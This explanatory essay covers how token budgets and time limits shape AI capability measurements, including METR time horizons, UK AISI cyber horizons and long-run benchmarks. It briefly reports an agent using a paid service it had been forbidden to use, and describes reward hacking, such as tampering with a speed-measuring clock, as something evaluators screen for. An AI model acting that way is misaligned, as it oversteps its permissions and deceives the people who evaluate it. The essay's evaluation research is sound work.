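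Some agents don't use all the time they have. In PostTrainBench, an agent gets ten hours and one graphics processor to train a small language model for a particular benchmark. According to METR staff, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex models stopped after about two to four hours on average. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *PostTrainBench* that among agents using the same scaffold, those that ran longer tended to score higher. This doesn't prove that the agents that stopped early would have scored higher by continuing, since a stronger model may both work longer and do better work.

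When Rank and colleagues tested the time limit directly, Claude Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten. They also tried 20-hour runs but abandoned them because the agents often chose to stop well before the tenth hour, in which case a higher limit makes no difference.

An agent can also lose track of the rules during a longer run. In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. At about hour seven, after several failed training attempts, it used the service to generate data anyway. Rank and colleagues think the restriction was probably no longer in its context by then.

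The comparison with people on PostTrainBench is lopsided too. The best agent in the March 2026 paper scored 23.2%, against 51.1% for the versions released by the models' developers. In the later conference version of *PostTrainBench*, the gap is narrower, at about 28% against 51%. The METR staff point out that even if an agent used tokens for the full ten hours, they would cost orders of magnitude less than the official versions did. But the official versions also took thousands of hours of graphics-processor time, which more tokens for the agent wouldn't make up for. The benchmark therefore limits both the agent's labour and its computing hardware.

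PaperBench, from OpenAI, asks agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. In the original tests, people with doctoral-level training scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. The METR staff think the agents' shorter time limit was reasonable in April 2025, when the best models levelled off after a few hours. They expect that models from April 2026 could use much more time, but they haven't tested this.

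WeirdML is a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. *Introducing the WeirdML Benchmark* estimates that one task would take a person several hours, and METR staff put the cost of that labour at hundreds of dollars. Agents spend at most a few dollars per run. In the regular version, the model writes a program without first exploring the data, and the best of five submissions counts. An agentic version gives the model a workspace where it can explore the data and train its own models, with a budget of 20 million tokens per task.

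WeirdML reports that its agentic version raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 76.4% to 87.9% and GPT-5.5's from 84.9% to 88.3%. The cost per run rose from $1.80 to $9.00 for Opus 4.7 and from $2.60 to $5.30 for GPT-5.5. Both models improved mostly by coming close to existing records more reliably, and they set few new ones. The agentic version also introduced a new scaffold and workspace along with the larger budget, so the gains can't be attributed to extra tokens alone. Even the larger budget was far below hundreds of dollars per run.

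The workspace also changed the effect of an old rule, which gives a submitted program 120 seconds to learn from the data and make its predictions. On four or five of the 17 tasks, the agents trained a model beforehand and pasted the finished weights into the submission, so the program only had to make predictions in that time. The rules allowed this, and it made little visible difference to most scores.

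The METR staff don't know at what point more tokens stop helping. They expect the largest gains on software projects that divide into parts and on experiments where an agent can try many options that take few resources to test. METR (2026) noted in July that most benchmarks for AI research report no human score, or only one at 8 or 40 hours. This means nobody can say at which budget an agent would overtake a person, or whether it already has.

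### Twenty-four hours on one task

*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) is the most extensive recent comparison of time budgets. It tested six models on 25 tasks in making AI software faster or more efficient. Each model attempted each task once, for 150 runs in all. The smallest tasks, called operators, involve speeding up a single calculation or data transfer. Modules are larger components, and systems are complete training or serving processes. Operator tasks had a 12-hour limit, and the others had 24 hours. Most tasks are scored on measures such as speed, which have no fixed maximum, so an agent can always try to improve.

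When an agent tried to finish early, the software prompted it to continue. Hu and colleagues describe three runs in which an agent declared the work complete and then improved its score by 7%, 14% and 25%. They selected these cases, so the figures don't show how much a typical agent would improve by continuing.

The ranking of the models changed with the time allowed. GPT-6 Astra led after a quarter of the budget, but Claude Opus 5.5 had overtaken it by halfway and finished well ahead. Hu and colleagues rank the models on each task and convert the average rank to a scale from 0 to 100. Astra's early lead on this scale was 84.0 to 79.2, or six places in total across 25 tasks, which could have been reversed if a few runs had gone differently. Opus 5.5's final lead of 91.2 to 75.2 amounts to 20 places, so it is much less likely to be reversed that way.

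In 135 of the 150 runs, the agent improved its best score during the second half of the budget. The median of these gains was about 3%, but 33 runs gained more than 10%. In 29 runs, the agent beat its previous best by more than 1% after at least a quarter of the budget without improvement, so a tester who stops a run because it looks stuck will sometimes miss a later gain.

Hu and colleagues also compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs that used the same total of graphics-processor hours. They tested Astra and Opus 5.5 on six tasks each. The best of four short runs reached 102.6% of the long run's score on operators, 96.9% on modules and 77.3% on systems. A complete system has many interacting parts, and an agent with only six hours may not get far enough to improve them together. Each percentage comes from only two tasks and two models, so only the gap for systems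 looks large enough to take seriously.

On all six tasks, Astra did better with one long run than with short runs, but Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on three of them. The result could also depend on when the tester stopped. At hour 12 of the long run on one module task, both models were behind their best 12-hour result. Opus 5.5 overtook it 40 minutes later, and Astra almost two hours later.

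Long sessions did much worse in another study from the same month. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model. On one machine-learning task scored out of 100, it averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. They calculate that doubling the session length would have had to add about 3.4 points to be worthwhile, because the same hours could be used for twice as many six-hour attempts. The result covers one task and a much weaker model than Astra or Opus 5.5, so it doesn't contradict Infrathon. It fits the tendency in the UK study for newer models to gain more from a single long session.

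Independent attempts have diminishing returns too. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is μ + σa_N, where a_N is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for a hundred. Ten attempts therefore put the expected best score about one and a half standard deviations above the mean, and another ninety raise it by only about one more. On the same task, single agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, which predicts about 70 for the best of ten, and Wang and colleagues measured 69.1.

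Wang and colleagues got past this by letting agents work together. Ten agents that could read each other's notes on a shared forum averaged 79.0, about ten points more than the best of ten agents working alone for the same time. The best of ten such teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on ten of twelve tasks. But a single team of all 100 agents scored lower than the best of the ten small teams on each of the four tasks where they tried it.

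## Why the longest tasks are cut off first

Testers often give every task in a benchmark the same token budget. That budget is many times what a model needs for a task that would take a person five minutes, but it may be too small for one that would take a week. The time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, so a strong model's result depends on the longest tasks in the set, where it is most likely to run out of tokens.

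### How a time horizon is calculated

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. For most of their 170 tasks, they paid professionals to attempt the task and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes 3 seconds, writing a program that converts data between formats takes 56 minutes, and greatly speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes 8 hours. Agents then attempted each task about eight times.

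A logistic curve relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the human time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fitted values of h and β are those that best match the agent's record. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes, and the curve predicts a 20% chance of success on an 8-hour task. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

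METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can run on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a 2-hour horizon can also have much better or worse than even odds on a particular 2-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

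A model's horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) formally defines a horizon for a given distribution of tasks. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

The estimates of how long tasks take people are rough. METR averages only successful attempts, but a person who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Measurements are scarcest for long tasks. In the release note for its current task suite, METR (2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of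 the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

In every variation ErnestScribbler tried, however, the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10%. If the human times are all too short, every model's horizon is too short as well, but the trend from one model to the next remains. A token cap is a more troublesome source of error because it affects some models much more than others.

### How many tokens a longer task takes

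For its July 2026 post, UK AISI looked up the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. The software results came from 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and the cyber results from 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. In both sets, this minimum rose with the time a person would need for the task, so wasteful agents can't be the whole explanation.

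UK AISI estimates, in round numbers, that an agent needs thousands of tokens to do what a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. In a footnote, it describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, but does not specify which quantity the exponent applies to.

The round numbers imply that tokens increase about a thousandfold from a one-minute task to a one-hour task, and about a millionfold from a one-minute task to one that takes a 40-hour week. These increases are too large if tokens grow as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, which is the natural reading. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute and a 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long, so tokens would increase at most 60-fold and 2,400-fold.

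The figures fit better if task length grows as the number of tokens raised to a power of about 0.7. If a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens, a one-hour task then takes about 1.7 million and a 40-hour task about 340 million. The last figure is still a few times too low, and an exponent of 1.0 fits badly in either direction. Missing tasks may explain part of the mismatch. A task appears in the data only if some agent solved it, so the data exclude tasks that needed more tokens than any test allowed. This makes long tasks appear to need fewer tokens than they do.

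The time a person needs for a single task is a weak guide to how many tokens an agent will use on it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared experts' difficulty ratings for coding tasks with the tokens agents used and found a Kendall's τ of only 0.32. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Those ratings cover a much narrower range than UK AISI's tasks do, which makes the overall trend harder to distinguish from noise.

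Newer models can also break the pattern. UK AISI estimates that six of its cyber tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with no more than 2.5 million tokens each. That is at most about 300,000 tokens per hour of human work, far below the "millions" in the round numbers. UK AISI warns that the minimum may change as models improve.

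### Failed, or only cut short

An agent might need a million tokens for each hour a task would take a human, and be able to complete tasks of up to 16 hours if given enough tokens. Under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, it solves the 1-hour and 2-hour tasks and fails every task of 3 hours or more. The logistic fit treats those failures as a lack of ability and puts the 50% horizon at roughly 2.5 hours. An agent that really couldn't do anything longer than 2.5 hours would get the same result, so the tester can't tell from the failures on long tasks which agent they have.

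Repeating the attempts doesn't help much. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens needed to solve a given task varies within a fairly narrow range on a logarithmic scale. Each task therefore has something close to a threshold. If an agent usually needs between 20 and 40 million tokens for a task, a hundred attempts of 2 million tokens each will probably all fail.

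If a patient is still alive when a medical study closes, the researchers record that the patient survived at least that long and call the observation right-censored. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) applies this method to AI agents. If an agent would need an amount of work T to finish and the tester stops it at a cap C, the tester observes only the smaller of the two. A run that hits the cap therefore shows only that T is greater than C.

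How a tester counts attempts that hit their token cap can change the estimated success rate considerably. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at one long task, five with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and five with a cap of 50 million. The short attempts all hit their cap, and three of the long ones succeed, after 10, 20 and 30 million tokens. Counting every unsuccessful attempt as a failure gives a success rate of 30%. But the five short attempts provide no evidence about what happens after 2.5 million tokens. If the tester treats them as cut short, the estimated success rate by 50 million tokens is three out of five, or 60%.

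The correction works only if the stopping point doesn't depend on how the attempt was going. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* states the formal condition that C must be independent of T, given the task and the time already run. A tester who stops runs that look stuck violates this condition, because the stopped runs are then mostly hopeless ones, and the 60% estimate would be too high. An agent that gives up or submits a wrong final answer with tokens left should count as a failure rather than a cut-off run. If all ten attempts had stopped at 2.5 million tokens, no correction could give the success rate at 50 million without an assumption about how the agent would have continued.

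UK AISI says it fits its horizons to "token-censored success rates". This appears to mean only that it takes long runs, cuts them off at a chosen token budget, and ignores any success that came later. The result is the horizon at that budget, and UK AISI does not try to estimate what the model would do without a cap. METR instead checks after each evaluation whether the model had a large enough token budget.

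### The Last Ones

UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, The Last Ones, shows the effect on a single long task. The network is small and undefended, and the agent starts with a foothold inside it. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the attack's 32 steps. No model it tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

UK AISI normally calculates its cyber horizons with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, a twelfth of that. Under that cap, every model would have failed The Last Ones, including the two that have since completed it. With up to 100 million tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the later version of Mythos Preview in 6.

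Thirty million tokens for 20 hours of human work is 1.5 million per hour, at least five times what Mythos Preview used to solve the six long tasks in the ordinary cyber suite. The kind of work may explain the difference. An expert can spend most of a day looking for the one weakness that solves a self-contained puzzle, and a model that spots it quickly saves nearly all of that time. A network attack takes many steps to carry out, even if none of them is hard to figure out.

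McFadyen and colleagues scored The Last Ones by the number of steps completed, which makes short runs more informative. A run that stopped at step 20 scores higher than one that never got past step 3. Both would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail measure.

### From 2 hours to 14

UK AISI recommends stating the token budget along with a model's time horizon. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in its suite.

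For the strongest models in its July 2026 post, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. That is about a sevenfold increase for 20 times the budget, so if the horizon grows as a power of the budget, the exponent is log 7 / log 20, or about 0.65.

Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a similar result in a separate cyber study, for which it worked with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the best models reached a 50% horizon of about three hours with 2 million tokens per task. According to a summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, rerunning GPT-5.3 Codex's failed tasks with 10 million tokens raised its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

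| Measurement | Budget (tokens) | Horizon | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, current frontier, 80% success | 2.5 → 50 million | 2 → 14 hours | 0.65 |
| UK AISI, one recent model, 80% success | 2.5 → 50 million | 40 minutes → 4 hours | 0.60 |
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex, 50% success | 2 → 10 million | 3.1 → 10.5 hours | 0.76 |

The Lyptus exponent is probably too high, because rerunning only the failures gave those tasks a second attempt as well as more tokens, while the earlier successes still counted.

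UK AISI's 14-hour estimate is also shaky. In its earlier post on cyber progress, UK AISI used a suite whose longest task was 12 hours, and wrote that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. In July it used a penalised fit, which discourages extreme values and can return a finite number even when an agent solves nearly every task. Unless UK AISI had added longer tasks by then, the 14-hour estimate is longer than any task the models attempted and depends partly on the penalty.

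The 2-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect record on the six longest tasks under the same cap. The model may have failed some shorter tasks, or the 2 hours may be a point on the fitted trend line rather than any one model's horizon. UK AISI doesn't specify which. The direction of the change is much more certain than the factor of seven.

Taken at face value, an exponent of 0.65 means that a tenfold longer horizon requires about 35 times as many tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord has also observed that tasks ten times as long require more than ten times as many tokens. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* offers a way to split the 35-fold increase into two parts. A tenfold rise only reflects the larger task, since a person would also charge ten times as much for ten times the work. The remaining factor of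 3.5 is an increase in the agent's cost relative to the person's.

This increase starts from a very low base at the budgets tested so far. UK AISI's earlier runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, which wouldn't pay for much of an expert's time. Some of the extra factor may also be unrelated to length, because longer tasks tend to be harder in other ways, and an agent that lacks a necessary skill will fail however many tokens it gets.

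### Why progress looks faster at a larger budget

Forecasters often care more about how quickly horizons double than about any one model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons for software tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks since late 2024, holding the budget at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. In July it reported that, for models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

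Raising the token budget makes the trend steeper because newer models' horizons grow by a larger factor than older models' do. If every model's horizon grew sevenfold, the whole line would move up on the usual logarithmic chart and its slope would stay the same. The cap has little effect on an older model, which fails most long tasks at any budget, but it stops a newer model partway through some long tasks that it could otherwise finish.

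Some invented figures for an older model show how large the effect can be. Suppose its horizon is 15 minutes at the small budget and 30 minutes at the large one, and that a model released a year later has UK AISI's frontier horizons of 2 hours and 14 hours at those budgets. The horizon then doubles three times over the year at the small budget and 4.8 times at the large one, which is 60% more doublings for the same two models.

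Applied to a doubling time of 4.7 months, a 60% steeper trend means doubling every 2.9 months. Over a year, horizons would grow 17-fold instead of sixfold. (This is only an illustration, since the 4.7 months covers a longer period than the comparison between budgets.)

These trends are based on few models and only six tasks of eight hours or more. Leaving out any one model changed the earlier doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, a much smaller change than 60%. But that check used the small budget. With the large budget, the strongest models are close to solving the whole suite, so their horizons are less certain. The steepening may also be specific to cybersecurity, where newer models clearly gain more from extra tokens. On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget, so a larger budget would hardly change the scores or the apparent pace of progress.

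A fixed number of tokens doesn't have a fixed cost either. If the price per token falls 20-fold in a year, the money that bought 2.5 million tokens will buy 50 million, and someone who spends the same amount per attempt will go from the older model's 15 minutes to the newer model's 14 hours. That is 5.8 doublings in a year, faster than the trend at either token budget.

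## When the models outgrow the test tasks

With a cap of 50 million tokens, the strongest models solved nearly all of UK AISI's cyber tasks, so a larger budget could have revealed little more about them. A model that solves every task in a set gets the same score whether it could also have solved tasks twice as long or fifty times as long. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the example of a really good model and an extremely good one that both score 100%, so nobody can tell them apart. Testers call such a benchmark saturated. METR's software tasks, the basis of the best-known time horizons, came close to saturation in early 2026.

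### Where the curve runs out of tasks

Rearranging the logistic curve behind METR's time horizons gives the 50% horizon, h, implied by a success rate of p on tasks of length t:

h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Here β is the steepness of the curve. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are ten tasks of 16 hours each, the agent tries each one once, and β is 1. Those ten results then imply the following horizons:

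| Tasks solved | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 24 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 37 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 64 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 144 hours |
| 10 of 10 | no upper limit |

The sixth success lengthens the horizon by 8 hours, and the ninth lengthens it by 80. The steepness, β, also matters more when the model succeeds at nearly all the tasks. If β is 0.8, five successes still imply a horizon of 16 hours, but nine imply about 250.

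METR estimates β from all the tasks, so even failures on very easy ones can move the horizon. Its fitting method, maximum likelihood, heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds about ten times as much to the penalty as a failure on a task with even odds. If a strong model fails a task that takes a person two minutes, the best fit is a flatter curve, which falls to 50% at a longer task length.

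As a test, described in a March 2026 note, METR counted every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. The model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better than the real one. Failures on tasks of 50 or 100 hours would have limited how far the fitted curve could extend, but the suite had no task over 30 hours.

### METR's suite from January to September 2026

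The tasks behind METR's original chart mostly took human contractors 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, adding 73 and removing 15. The number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the 95% confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the time-horizon estimate to 2.3 times. The new estimate is 5 hours 20 minutes, and the top of its interval is about 12 hours.

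The new suite also changed the estimates. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration came from changing the test.

Models nearly outgrew the larger suite within a month. On February 20, METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. To calculate the interval, METR repeatedly draws random sets of tasks from the suite and refits the curve to each. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because some draws happen to include few of the long tasks that the model failed,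 which produces very long horizons. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks of more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including 4 reliably, and never solved the other 5.

On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview was the last model on the chart, according to the October 2026 paper *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

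In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested, though it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. METR couldn't establish an upper bound and wrote that it would need more hard tasks to do so. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgement partly on the trend across earlier models and on a little information from Anthropic.

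By September, METR was relying much more on the developer. It based its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on past trends and on material from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It supplemented these with only a small number of its own tests (METR, 2026).

### Why longer tasks are hard to make

METR wants each task to be a coherent piece of work, so it can't create longer tasks just by writing longer instructions. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems, for example, don't count as a 1,000-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes another fault.

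Evaluators then have to measure how long each task takes a person. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, and typically collects about four attempts per task. Four full attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours, so thirty such tasks would take 4,800 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, that would cost $480,000, not including the cost of designing the tasks. For comparison, *GPQA*, a set of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000 to make, a price that shocked many academics in 2024, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

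Many attempts also yield no usable time, because the person gives up or gets the task wrong. METR lacked a valid measurement for 29% of its 228 tasks, including most of the longest. In such cases a researcher estimates the length, sometimes after consulting an expert. From tasks that had both an estimate and a measured time, METR concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of single timed attempts within a factor of three. Timing has the advantage that errors partly cancel when several people do the same task. METR's error model implies that the average of four successful attempts usually falls within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length.

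METR is especially likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest labels, so a model that solves them will appear to have a longer time horizon than it really has.

Some tasks are also faulty. For the January update, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and revised another 53, or two in five altogether, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring program had errors, or an agent could easily exploit the scoring. For example, an agent asked to make a program faster might tamper with the clock that measures its speed. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs before settling the scores. A missed case matters most among the longest tasks. In the ten-task example, one false success would raise the horizon from 64 hours to 144.

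Even a small share of faulty tasks would make very high reliability impossible to measure. In a note on common misreadings of its work, METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths. The share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible to pass, a perfect agent would score 98% and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

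### How much the estimates depend on METR's choices

In its March note, METR also tested how much its horizons would change under other reasonable methods. On March 3, it corrected the fit by removing a term that had favoured flatter curves, which shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The table shows the larger effects of alternatives that METR considered but didn't adopt.

| Alternative | Effect on the 50% horizon |
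|---|---|
| Other plausible curve shapes | up to 35% shorter for recent models |
| Private tasks only | 40% shorter for Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% shorter for recent models |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | about 30% shorter for frontier models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% is possible |

Opus 4.6's 40% drop on private tasks came almost entirely from excluding *RE-Bench*, whose five tasks are all public. On four of them, it succeeded in 86 to 100% of attempts, compared with 0 to 50% for Opus 4.5. Training on the public tasks could have produced such a jump, but Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the overall result.

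When METR used only private tasks and also corrected for errors in task lengths, Opus 4.6's horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, just above the 5.3-hour lower end of the published interval. METR still considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these decisions, because it often doubles or halves a horizon.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of the human times showed that the trend across models is more robust than any single horizon estimate. But if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger contractors, the human times for those tasks would be too short relative to those for easy tasks, and the error wouldn't cancel out in the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and asked METR for the data.

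Such an error matters more over a short stretch of the trend than over a long one. METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. A twofold error that builds up gradually over the whole range changes the count by one doubling, or about 8%. But an increase from 2 hours to 12 is only 2.6 doublings, so a twofold error within that stretch would change the count by nearly 40%. The long-run trend is therefore much less sensitive to such errors than any claim that progress has recently sped up. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has raised the same concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion times.

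A tenfold increase in horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian estimate each task's difficulty for AI from the models' results and compare it with the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore required much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their statistical model predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did, but it can't show whether this relationship holds for tasks that take weeks.

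Other critics disagree about whether METR's time horizons are too high or too low. According to *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, METR overstates 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with METR's human contractors, who also fail more often on longer tasks. It defines a model's horizon as the longest task length at which the model is still more reliable than people. Horizons defined this way doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

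### The update of November 2026

On November 20, METR published new measurements of the abilities that matter most for automating AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's new task suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones.

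*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. It puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier ones. Doubling Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February every 3.6 months gives about 46 hours by September, when Irregular reported its tests of Astra. But the starting point could have been anything from 5 to 66 hours, so the close match may be luck.

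A 40-hour task is also longer than anything in the old suite, and timing people as they complete one is expensive. If estimates for such tasks are as rough as METR's earlier ones, a task labelled 40 hours could easily take a person 10 hours or 160. An error in the label directly distorts the horizon, even if the scoring program correctly records whether the agent succeeded.

The results were weaker where the work called for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both statements can be true only if a design can pass METR's bar without its staff finding it useful. In another test, models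 were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Clean tasks and ordinary work

The gap between METR's suite and everyday work had already drawn criticism. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut problems because a computer must be able to mark each attempt as a success or a failure. For the best model available on September 1, he extrapolates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Comparing each company's figure with an extrapolation for its own models reduces the ratios to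 33 and 41.

Part of this gap comes from Naam's extrapolation. He derived the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score; METR didn't measure it. METR's own 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 in February was about 1 hour 10 minutes. If that doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 4 to 5 hours by September, about a sixth of Naam's figure. That is still around 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so Naam's extrapolation can't explain the whole gap.

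An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as assigned. If a quarter of employees' requests were impossible because of, say, missing files or contradictory instructions, even a perfect model would have no 80% horizon. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum.

METR concedes much of the criticism. It says an 8-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do in 8 hours than to what an experienced employee could, because METR's test tasks require no knowledge of a particular company or its code. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests. In earlier work, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

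Its main defence is that the rate of growth matters more than any one model's horizon. If real work were always 20 times harder for models than test tasks, the doubling time would be the same for both. Naam disputes this too, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. But four months is a short period, and employees may give a better model harder work, which would hide some of its improvement.

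METR also points out that developers can train models on any task that a computer can grade automatically, so models get extensive practice at this kind of work. More realistic tasks don't easily solve this problem, because METR would have to make them more realistic than the developers' training tasks to avoid overestimating real-world performance. Human graders can judge work that a program can't, as they did with the evaluation designs, but METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on such hard-to-verify tasks.

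## What models have done in runs of days and weeks

METR's old suite had no task longer than 30 hours, and UK AISI's longest runs ended at 100 million tokens. Several groups have run agents far beyond those limits, on work that would take a person weeks or months. If ordinary tests miss important abilities, those abilities should appear in these runs. The table lists four well-documented cases and SWE-Marathon, a benchmark on which most runs failed.

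| Work | Model | Duration | Agents | Tokens or cost | Human help | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the program gotree | Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 hours | 1 | $251 | None | Hidden tests |
| Writing a C compiler | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 weeks | 16 | $20,000 | Monitoring | Test suite, compiling real programs |
| Publishing an iPhone app | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 days | 1, plus helpers it started | About $1,000 | Five interventions | Apple's review |
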